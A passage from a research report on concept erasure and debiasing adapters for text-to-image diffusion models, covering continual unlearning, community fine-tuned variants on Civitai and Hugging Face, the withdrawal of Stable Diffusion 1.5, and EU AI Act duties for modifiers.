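Transfer also requires the teacher's weights and a student with the same architecture, which rules it out for FLUX Schnell. FLUX SCFM is probably the easiest case because it is FLUX Dev plus a LoRA for speed, so the erasure is a second addition to the same weights it was trained on. Distillation changed Turbo much more, so the improvement from transfer there is better evidence that students keep their teachers' representations of concepts.

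Gandikota and Bau's attribute adapters support the same conclusion, since they kept roughly the same strength on SDXL's fast versions. But an erasure has to work on nearly every attempt, so the same loss of strength would matter more for safety than it does for adapters that change how something looks.

No one has tried SPM on a few-step model. SPMs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked on DreamShaper-8, at least in the sample pictures, and DreamShaper-8's few-step version has the same kind of layers, so the test would take little work.

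### Portable debiasing

Unlike an erasure module, a debiasing module has to produce a mix of people across many pictures. *FairGen* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains one SPM-style adapter for each category, such as "female" and "male", and picks one at random for each picture. If both have a probability of one half, about half of the pictures should show women. The proportions aren't stored in the weights, so the operator can change them without further training.

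The training target resembles ESD's with the sign reversed:

target = group + η × (category − group).

Here "group" is the frozen model's prediction for a neutral prompt such as "CEO", and "category" is its prediction for "female". The adapter learns to move the "group" prediction towards the "category" prediction, so it needs no photographs or classifier. It is attached only to the cross-attention layers. Jiang and colleagues got worse results with adapters on all layers when they balanced gender and race together.

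The discrepancy is the distance between the target shares and a classifier's average output, measured over 100 pictures for each of 100 occupations. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it fell from 0.424 to 0.003 for gender and from 0.384 to 0.095 for race. A gender discrepancy of 0.424 corresponds to an 80 to 20 split between two genders. A race discrepancy of 0.095 would result if one of four racial groups made up 33 percent of the people and the other three shared the rest equally.

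FairGen is also the only debiasing method here with a measured transfer test. Jiang and colleagues trained its adapters on version 2.1 and used them on three older versions.

| Model on which the adapters ran | Discrepancy, gender | Discrepancy, race |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (trained here) | 0.003 | 0.095 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.006 | 0.096 |
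| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.006 | 0.097 |

The gender differences are no larger than chance would produce. When adapters are drawn at random for 10,000 pictures, the share of women typically differs from one half by about 0.5 percentage points, a discrepancy of 0.007. By this measure, the adapters worked as well on the older versions as on their own version.

Two things make the result hard to interpret. First, the scores are so low that they must pool all the occupations. If Jiang and colleagues had scored each occupation separately, chance would have produced an average of about 0.056 with 100 pictures each. In a pooled score, too many male CEOs can cancel out too many female nurses, so a good total doesn't guarantee balance within each occupation. Second, some of the cross-attention layers in versions 1.4 and 1.5 take shorter text vectors than those in 2.1, and Jiang and colleagues don't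 explain in their description of the test how they fitted the adapters. Transfer from 2.1 to 2.0 is easy to believe because the two share an encoder and a history. An almost perfect score on the 1.x versions is more surprising, and someone should try to reproduce it.

*LightFair* (2025) reduces bias by fine-tuning the text encoder with a LoRA. The CLIP vector for "CEO" is closer to the average vector for pictures of men than to the average for pictures of women, so the LoRA moves the vector for the neutral prompt until the two distances are equal. On an imbalance scale where lower is better, this reduced gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 on version 2.1. Race bias fell from 0.54 to 0.18 and from 0.63 to 0.40, respectively.

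Each version had its own debiased encoder, and the main results don't include a test of one model's encoder on another. Such an encoder should in principle be easy to share, since variants that keep the original encoder could swap in the new file. It might be less effective in a variant, though, because the denoising network amplifies any imbalance left in the text vectors, and a variant's network may amplify it more than the source model's does.

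To protect picture quality, *LightFair* uses the original encoder for roughly the first quarter of the noise schedule and then switches to the debiased one. This suits a sampler with dozens of steps but would cause difficulty in a few-step model. A four-step student would use the original encoder for its whole first step, which already settles the main structure of the picture. A one-step student couldn't switch encoders at all.

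d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, use "once" in another sense. Their adapter has to be trained for each generator, but it then serves any attribute that the operator can describe in a few sentences. It reads the generator's inner activations while a picture is still noisy and predicts where the finished picture will lie in a space shared by images and text. Two sentences, such as "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses", define a direction in that space. At every step, the method assigns the pictures in a batch to the two values in the chosen proportions, giving each picture the value it is already closer to where the quotas allow, and pushes it that way.

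On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same adapter reduced the discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. DiffLens, which uses labelled pictures for each attribute, did much better on gender (0.046) and age (0.049) but worse on race (0.401). The adapter's weaker results on gender and age are a moderate drawback when nobody has labelled the attribute.

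| Method | Reusable part | Tested on a model other than the one it was trained for? |
|---|---|---|
| FairGen | One small adapter per category | Yes, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0 |
| *LightFair* | Debiased text encoder | Not in the main results, which use a separate encoder for each version |
| *Debias Anything* | Adapter that predicts the content of the finished picture | No, it moves between attributes and not between models |

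A portable module can't add what the recipient model is unable to generate. d'Audiffret and colleagues found that male nurses remained hard to generate with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the model so rarely produces them. This could be a bigger problem for few-step students that have lost some of their teacher's variety. d'Audiffret and colleagues also point out that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero, and the same is true of FairGen's random draw.

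### When removal requests arrive one after another

The list of things to erase has been fixed so far, but in practice it can grow as artists or celebrities object and new laws add items. The obvious response is to run the erasure method again on the already edited model. George, Murata and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*.

George and colleagues removed ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 one at a time, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, golf balls, Van Gogh's style and apples, and averaged the results over five random orders. A vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures. The table gives percentages after one, five and ten removals. "Removed" is how often the erasure succeeded. "Related" is the share of correct pictures for neighbouring concepts, such as Impressionism after the removal of Van Gogh,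 and "general" is the same share for unrelated prompts. The original model's accuracy was 89 percent. DUGE is an earlier method for successive removals, and LACU is their own.

| Method | Removed | Related | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 97 → 83 → 93 | 60 → 30 → 13 | 75 → 35 → 15 |
| UCE | 99 → 86 → 96 | 65 → 30 → 8 | 39 → 26 → 5 |
| MACE | 99 → 94 → 97 | 69 → 6 → 3 | 83 → 3 → 2 |
| Meta-unlearning | 97 → 95 → 100 | 45 → 10 → 2 | 78 → 9 → 1 |
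| Concept Ablation | 95 → 89 → 90 | 73 → 58 → 34 | 84 → 64 → 34 |
| DUGE | 96 → 69 → 74 | 70 → 73 → 62 | 85 → 80 → 73 |
| Gradient projection | 99 → 86 → 83 | 68 → 69 → 61 | 85 → 78 → 71 |
| LACU | 99 → 89 → 90 | 84 → 80 → 72 | 89 → 87 → 87 |

After ten removals, most of the methods designed for a single use had ruined the model. Their high removal scores then mean little, because a model that can't draw anything also can't draw a removed concept such as Pikachu. The UCE row needs some caution because UCE had already badly damaged unrelated pictures after one removal. But the decline is too widespread for one badly tuned method to explain.

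George and colleagues give two main reasons. First, most methods redirect every prompt for a concept to the same substitute, such as the empty prompt, whatever else the prompt describes, which changes the model more than necessary. Second, the damage is greatest among the concept's neighbours, which the model represents in similar ways, and most methods do nothing special to protect them. Every new removal then starts from the damaged model. ESD, for example, would take its training targets from a frozen copy of that model, so it has no information about what the original could do.

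Meta-unlearning performed almost the worst of all. Its self-destruct mechanism, which further training triggers, may be partly responsible, because removing another concept later also trains the model, although not on the concept that was erased first.

A fixed substitute can also cause trouble if it later has to be erased itself. For example, a developer who has redirected "Mickey Mouse" to "mouse" may later have to remove mice.

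### Smaller edits and protected neighbours

LACU chooses a separate substitute for each prompt. A language model proposes ten versions of the prompt that keep the scene and replace only the unwanted concept. For an apple on a board, one version might be a peach on a board. LACU then measures how differently the current model treats two prompts, a and b:

distance(a, b) = average of (prediction for a − prediction for b)²,

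over the same set of noisy inputs. If the model predicts 5 for the apple, 4.5 for the peach and 2 for the empty prompt, the distances are 0.25 and 9. LACU picks the peach, so the edit has to move the prediction by only 0.5 instead of 3.

Training uses a frozen copy of the model from before the current removal. The model being trained learns to match its output for the apple prompt to the frozen copy's output for the peach prompt. For the ten concepts closest to apples by the same distance measure, it learns to keep producing the same output as the frozen copy. George and colleagues call this replay, and they mix in some random prompts for wider coverage. A third loss term penalises changes to the weights.

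This is nearly the opposite of SPM's anchoring loss, which mostly samples concepts far from the target. Lyu and colleagues wanted synonyms to disappear with the concept, and they acknowledge that removing Mickey also alters Minnie. LACU depends on its list of neighbours containing no synonyms. The better choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about leaving a synonym that still produces the erased concept or about losing a neighbouring concept.

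After ten removals, LACU kept 72 percent accuracy on related concepts and 87 percent on general prompts, 2 points below the original model. Gradient projection, which restricts the direction of each update as PGU does, kept 61 percent on related concepts and 71 percent on general prompts. DUGE kept about as much as gradient projection but was less reliable at removing concepts. ESD scored higher than LACU on removal, 93 percent to 90, but the resulting model got only 15 percent of general prompts right.

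The choice of substitute and neighbours matters a good deal. With one generic substitute and the rest of LACU unchanged, accuracy after ten removals was 41 percent on related concepts and 55 percent on general prompts. Choosing them by CLIP similarity gave 61 and 78 percent. Replay matters more than the penalty on weight changes, since accuracy on related concepts was 39 percent without replay and 61 percent without the penalty. The language model seems unnecessary, since a version with fixed templates did about as well on retention (81 and 87 percent) but removed slightly less (85 percent).

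Each removal takes about an hour on three H100 graphics cards. George and colleagues found artistic styles harder to remove cleanly than objects and people, because so many pictures share their features. They also note that ten removals are few compared with the hundreds or thousands a model might need over its lifetime. The comparison doesn't include few-step students, which each edit may harm more.

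A developer who keeps the original weights can more simply erase the whole list again from the original every time it grows. MACE and UCE can erase many concepts at once, as in Suriyakumar and colleagues' test with 100 celebrities. Starting over takes longer with a method like ESD. At 0.7 hours per concept, ten separate requests would take 0.7 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 38.5 hours instead of 7. Handling requests in monthly batches would reduce this time, but the people concerned would have to wait.

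Separate modules avoid the accumulation in another way. Each is trained on the untouched source model, so the order of requests makes no difference, and a developer can reverse a removal by deleting a file. With SPM, pictures of Pikachu changed much less after three removals than with the other methods, and sample pictures remained coherent with 20 Disney characters erased. Each module adds 0.15 seconds per picture, which limits how many can be used. With 1,000 modules, a picture that otherwise takes 3 seconds would take 150 seconds longer. The software could skip modules whose strength is close to zero for a given prompt, but it would then rely on comparing text vectors to recognise every prompt that needs them. George and colleagues' main comparison leaves out SPM, so there is no direct evidence on whether many small modules preserve a model better than one carefully updated set of weights.

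## Community variants: what surveys find and who must act

A developer who keeps an image generator in-house can load a new erasure module or start again from the original weights. The developer can't do this for copies that other people have downloaded and changed. Surveys of community variants show what users make from released models but rarely test whether a particular protection survived.

### A survey of 103 models

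Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 of the roughly 56,000 text-to-image models then on Hugging Face. The models they tested dated from August 2022 to December 2024. Each model made three pictures of every object in a random set of 100. A captioning network listed what the pictures showed, and the researchers calculated three measures.

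The first, hallucination, compares the objects in the prompt with those in the caption:

hallucination = 1 − (objects in both / objects in either).

If the prompt is for an apple on a table and the caption includes an apple, a table, a plate and a window, two of the four captioned objects appear in the prompt, so the score is 0.5.

The second measure, distribution bias, covers only objects that the prompt didn't mention. Vice and colleagues count how often each one appears across all the pictures, sort the counts, rescale them to run from 1 down to 0, and take the area under the curve. Counts of 11, 6 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0, with an area of 1. Counts of 11, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.1 and 0, with an area of 0.6. A smaller area means a few of these objects dominate, which they treat as more bias.

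The third measure, the miss rate, is the share of pictures in which a classifier doesn't recognise the requested object. The combined score is

−[ln(distribution) + ln(1 − hallucination) + ln(1 − miss rate)],

and a higher score means more bias. The table gives the average for each type of model, with the standard deviation of the combined score in brackets.

| Model type | Distribution (lower is more biased) | Hallucination | Miss rate | Combined score |
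|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation (general-purpose) | 10.8 | 0.52 | 0.2% | −1.60 (0.31) |
| Photo-realism | 11.1 | 0.54 | under 0.1% | −1.59 (0.29) |
| Art | 10.0 | 0.62 | 5.4% | −1.16 (0.79) |
| Animation | 10.4 | 0.60 | 8.3% | −1.15 (1.13) |

Art and animation models score worse on average, and their scores worsened over the period while those of foundation models improved. But a few extreme models account for much of the difference. The classifier failed to recognise the requested object in 79 percent of one animation model's pictures. The least biased of all 103 models, Inkpunk, is an art model.

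The survey's main limitation is that its prompts are for objects, so it contains almost no information about the sex, race or age of the people a model depicts. A model trained to draw one cartoon character regardless of the prompt also scores very poorly, even if that is what its users want. Vice and colleagues acknowledge that much of this bias is intentional.

The categories also don't separate source models from variants, so individual scores are more useful here. The foundation group includes Juggernaut XL, a community fine-tune of SDXL, while SDXL itself is in the photo-realism group. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores −1.64, while two variants from the same 1.x family, a version of DreamShaper and Realistic Vision 2.0, score −2.06 and −1.02. Among the distilled models, SD-Turbo scores better than Stable Diffusion 2.1, but SDXL-Turbo scores worse than SDXL. By this measure, a variant's score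 depends more on how someone modified the model than on which model they started from.

### Sexualised pictures of women on Civitai

The best evidence concerning people comes from Civitai, a platform for sharing image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers more than 40 million pictures and 231,252 models and adapters published there up to the end of 2024. The share of pictures that Civitai rated not safe for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024.

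The researchers also ran a classifier on a sample of 40,636 pictures and found 6.24 women for every man. The women looked 24 on average and the men 31. Of the pictures of women, 85 percent were rated above the mildest level, compared with 74 percent of pictures of men. Part of that difference may come from the rating software, since such classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men.

These figures describe what users chose to make and post. To see what the models produce without such requests, Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded complete models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", using the same starting noise for each. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the sources of most of the ten, showed the same tendency less strongly. This is the most direct comparison between source models and popular variants,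 but it offers only a small set of sample pictures, without counts.

One explanation is how people label training pictures. Many use software that writes the captions automatically. Wagner and Cetinic could identify this software for about 11,000 popular models and adapters, and more than 70 percent of these had used labels from Danbooru, an anime picture site whose vocabulary contains many explicit terms. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one sexual label. In Kim and colleagues' tests, training on Danbooru pictures restored the most erased nudity. Ordinary community training may therefore undo more of an erasure than training on the harmless pictures used in most experiments.

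Neither survey compares variants of a debiased model with variants of an ordinary one. A researcher could do so by debiasing a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning the copy and the original on the same popular picture sets, and counting the men and women each variant generates for gender-neutral prompts. If the fine-tuning pictures determine the result, the two sets of variants would be equally skewed.

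### Variants made to depict real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted variants intended to depict identifiable people. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Some depict people who are hardly public figures, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wagner and Cetinic searched the same site using a different marker and found 33,804 such adapters, so the two counts largely overlap and shouldn't be added.

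Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 percent of the FLUX variants were meant to depict a real person, and 96 percent of these targeted women. They generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the study measures the variants' apparent purpose, not what they can produce.

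These variants limit what developers can achieve by erasing identities from a source model. A developer can remove a list of celebrities, but an adapter trained on new photographs can add someone the source model could never depict. Erasing nudity could still reduce the harm such an adapter does, if the erasure survives the adapter's training.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 already had many descendants when its publisher withdrew it. Runway created the model with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a collection of links to more than five billion captioned web pictures.

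In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the LAION-5B dataset. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, 404 Media reported. LAION, which had published the dataset, took it offline. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, wanted platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, according to Fortune (2023).

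LAION released a cleaned version of the collection in August 2024 (404 Media, 2024). That month, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. The model had remained easy to download until then, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. Thiel called for withdrawing the remaining "tainted models".

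Removing the original page had little visible effect on use. On the page of one derived model, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told other users in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down* that the source was gone and they should use another copy. Around the start of 2025, Hawkins and colleagues still found more than 3 million monthly downloads of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 base model on Hugging Face, presumably from such copies. In January 2025, more than 20 of the 30 most downloaded adapters in Wagner and Cetinic's list were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The ranking uses lifetime downloads, which favours older files, but all of these adapters were still available and need only a compatible model to work.

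Cleaning the data couldn't change any of these models, because a trained network no longer uses its training pictures. Correcting the source model wouldn't have changed the models derived from it either. Suppose a weight in the source is 10 and a user's fine-tuning raises it to 11. If the developer later corrects the source weight to 6, the variant's weight is still 11, and the user would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected source. An adapter that adds 1 is easier to update because loading it onto the corrected model gives 7, but loading it onto an old copy still gives 11. Unlike much software, a file of weights can't check for updates automatically.

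### Licences and platform rules

A licence can impose conditions that the weights can't enforce. For example, Black Forest Labs' licence for the larger FLUX.2 [klein] model requires a filter, but this requirement works only if users follow it or the company acts against those who don't.

European rules give developers some reason to keep such conditions light. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions, but not a ban on commercial use. The Commission also expects that people who modify the model can publish the result under different terms, so a variant's licence may lack the safety conditions in the source model's licence.

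Platforms can remove variants whatever their licences say. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could generate them. In May 2025, it banned all models of real people, citing new legislation and pressure from payment companies (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The models were still there more than a week after that report (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

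Hugging Face prohibits sexual content created without the explicit consent of the people shown. It also requires users, before uploading a model, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material, according to a policy text captured in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies. This is one of the few rules that require uploaders to consider, before publishing, what a model could do. The captured text does not specify which steps are appropriate, but testing the model against its source model would be an obvious one.

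Enforcement seems much weaker than the written policy. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined Hugging Face's Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without installing it. The audit used a language model to read the source code of the most popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 percent showed any check on the output, and none checked the prompts or uploaded pictures. Most publishers evidently don't install a filter when they put a model online, as expected when filters are separate from the model.

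Bouchaud and Semenzin also gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person, and seven complied with a simple request to undress them. Editing models change an existing picture, so this isn't a direct test of text-to-image variants. The audit also relied partly on automatic classification. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that after the audit was published, the French children's commissioner referred the matter to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom, and to Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

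### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, usually whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Commission normally counts an image generator as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. If a developer uploads such a model to a hosting platform, the developer, not the platform, is the provider.

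Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². A much higher figure applies to models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models.

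A typical LoRA is nowhere near this threshold. Hawkins and colleagues cite a tutorial that advertises LoRA training in as little as 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. If the card performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a fast one, the run takes at most

900 seconds × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

That is about 1/120,000 of the threshold. The card would have to run at full speed for three and a half years to reach it.

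Much heavier modifications also fall short of the one-third threshold. According to its model card, Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 200,000 A100 GPU hours to train, which puts the threshold at about 67,000. The largest distillation run that Patel and colleagues cite took 2,592. Stable Diffusion 2.0 may not count as a general-purpose model either. If the GPUs ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, training took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than the guidelines' threshold of 10²³.

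According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission intended the threshold to make modifiers providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without excessive paperwork. This is reasonable for documentation rules, since a small LoRA adds little to document, but the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether a protection has survived. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that models began generating erased celebrities again within 20 fine-tuning steps, and merging two models can weaken an erasure without any training.

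The one-third threshold is harder to apply when a model is changed repeatedly. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's successive changes are added together. Community variants are often modified by several people in turn, which makes a running total even harder to keep.

A modifier who crosses the threshold still wouldn't have to preserve an erasure. For models without systemic risk, the new provider must document the modification, have a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, though open-source releases can be exempt from the documentation. None of these duties includes testing whether the variant produces more nudity or a less balanced mix of people than its source. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say, but the Commission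 bases its enforcement on them. According to the FAQ, enforcement with fines begins on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a separate measure that deals with the harm more directly. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe, it would ban AI systems that are designed to create intimate pictures of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The Council still had to adopt the ban, which was due to apply from 2 December 2026. Because the ban concerns AI systems, it fits a website that runs a variant better than a file of weights that users download and run at home.

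### The case for duties on developers, hosts and modifiers

Source developers can protect many variants at once. ResAlign, for example, kept most nudity from returning during harmless fine-tuning and required nothing from the person doing the fine-tuning. A developer could also fine-tune, merge and distil its own model before release and publish how well the protections held up. This work matters most before release because withdrawing a model doesn't remove existing copies. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed in use after Runway withdrew it.

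Developers can fairly object that they can't control what others do with the weights, and that every known erasure method weakens when a model is trained on explicit pictures. This is a good argument against making them liable for every variant, but a weaker one against requiring them to test their models under ordinary fine-tuning, which they can predict and which takes little computation compared with training the source model.

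Only hosts can both see a large share of the variants and remove them. They also have fewer uploaders to deal with than files. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 users had uploaded all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, and that one user had uploaded 975. They recommend banning repeat offenders and requiring evidence of consent before a platform accepts a model of a real person.

Civitai appears to have enforced some rules successfully. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues, who judged models by their names and descriptions, found none meant to produce photorealistic depictions of minors. But Wagner and Cetinic examined the captions stored inside popular model files and found that 5.6 percent of the models with readable captions included labels that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. A host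 could automatically scan files for such labels at upload.

Some banned models move to other sites, as the copies on Hugging Face show. This is the usual objection to placing duties on hosts, but those 5,000 copies are only about a seventh of the number that had been on Civitai. Private copies can't be counted, though a model that is harder to find will probably have fewer users. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another platform, Tensor.Art, introduced similar restrictions under pressure from payment companies. If the large hosts had the same rules, there would be less reason to move a banned model.

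Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* rightly says that models are harder to moderate than ordinary content. A moderator can look at a picture, but has to run a model to find out what it does. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models of all kinds in July 2026, so testing every one would take a lot of work, but testing the most downloaded image generators and adapters would be far more manageable. At 3 seconds per picture, generating 1,000 test pictures with a variant and another 1,000 with its source model takes 100 minutes on one graphics card.

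Only modifiers know which pictures they used and what they wanted the model to do. A duty to name the source model, describe the training pictures and state whether the source's filters or adapters are still in place would take a few minutes to meet, and would help hosts find models derived from one that its developer later withdraws. A duty to test is harder to justify for hobbyists, since the 100-minute comparison takes longer than training a small LoRA. It makes more sense for companies and for people whose variants become popular.

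People who deliberately make abusive models are unlikely to fill in such a form honestly, so removal by hosts and criminal law are more suitable for them. A 2024 EU directive already requires member states to criminalise making and publishing manipulated sexual pictures of people without their consent.
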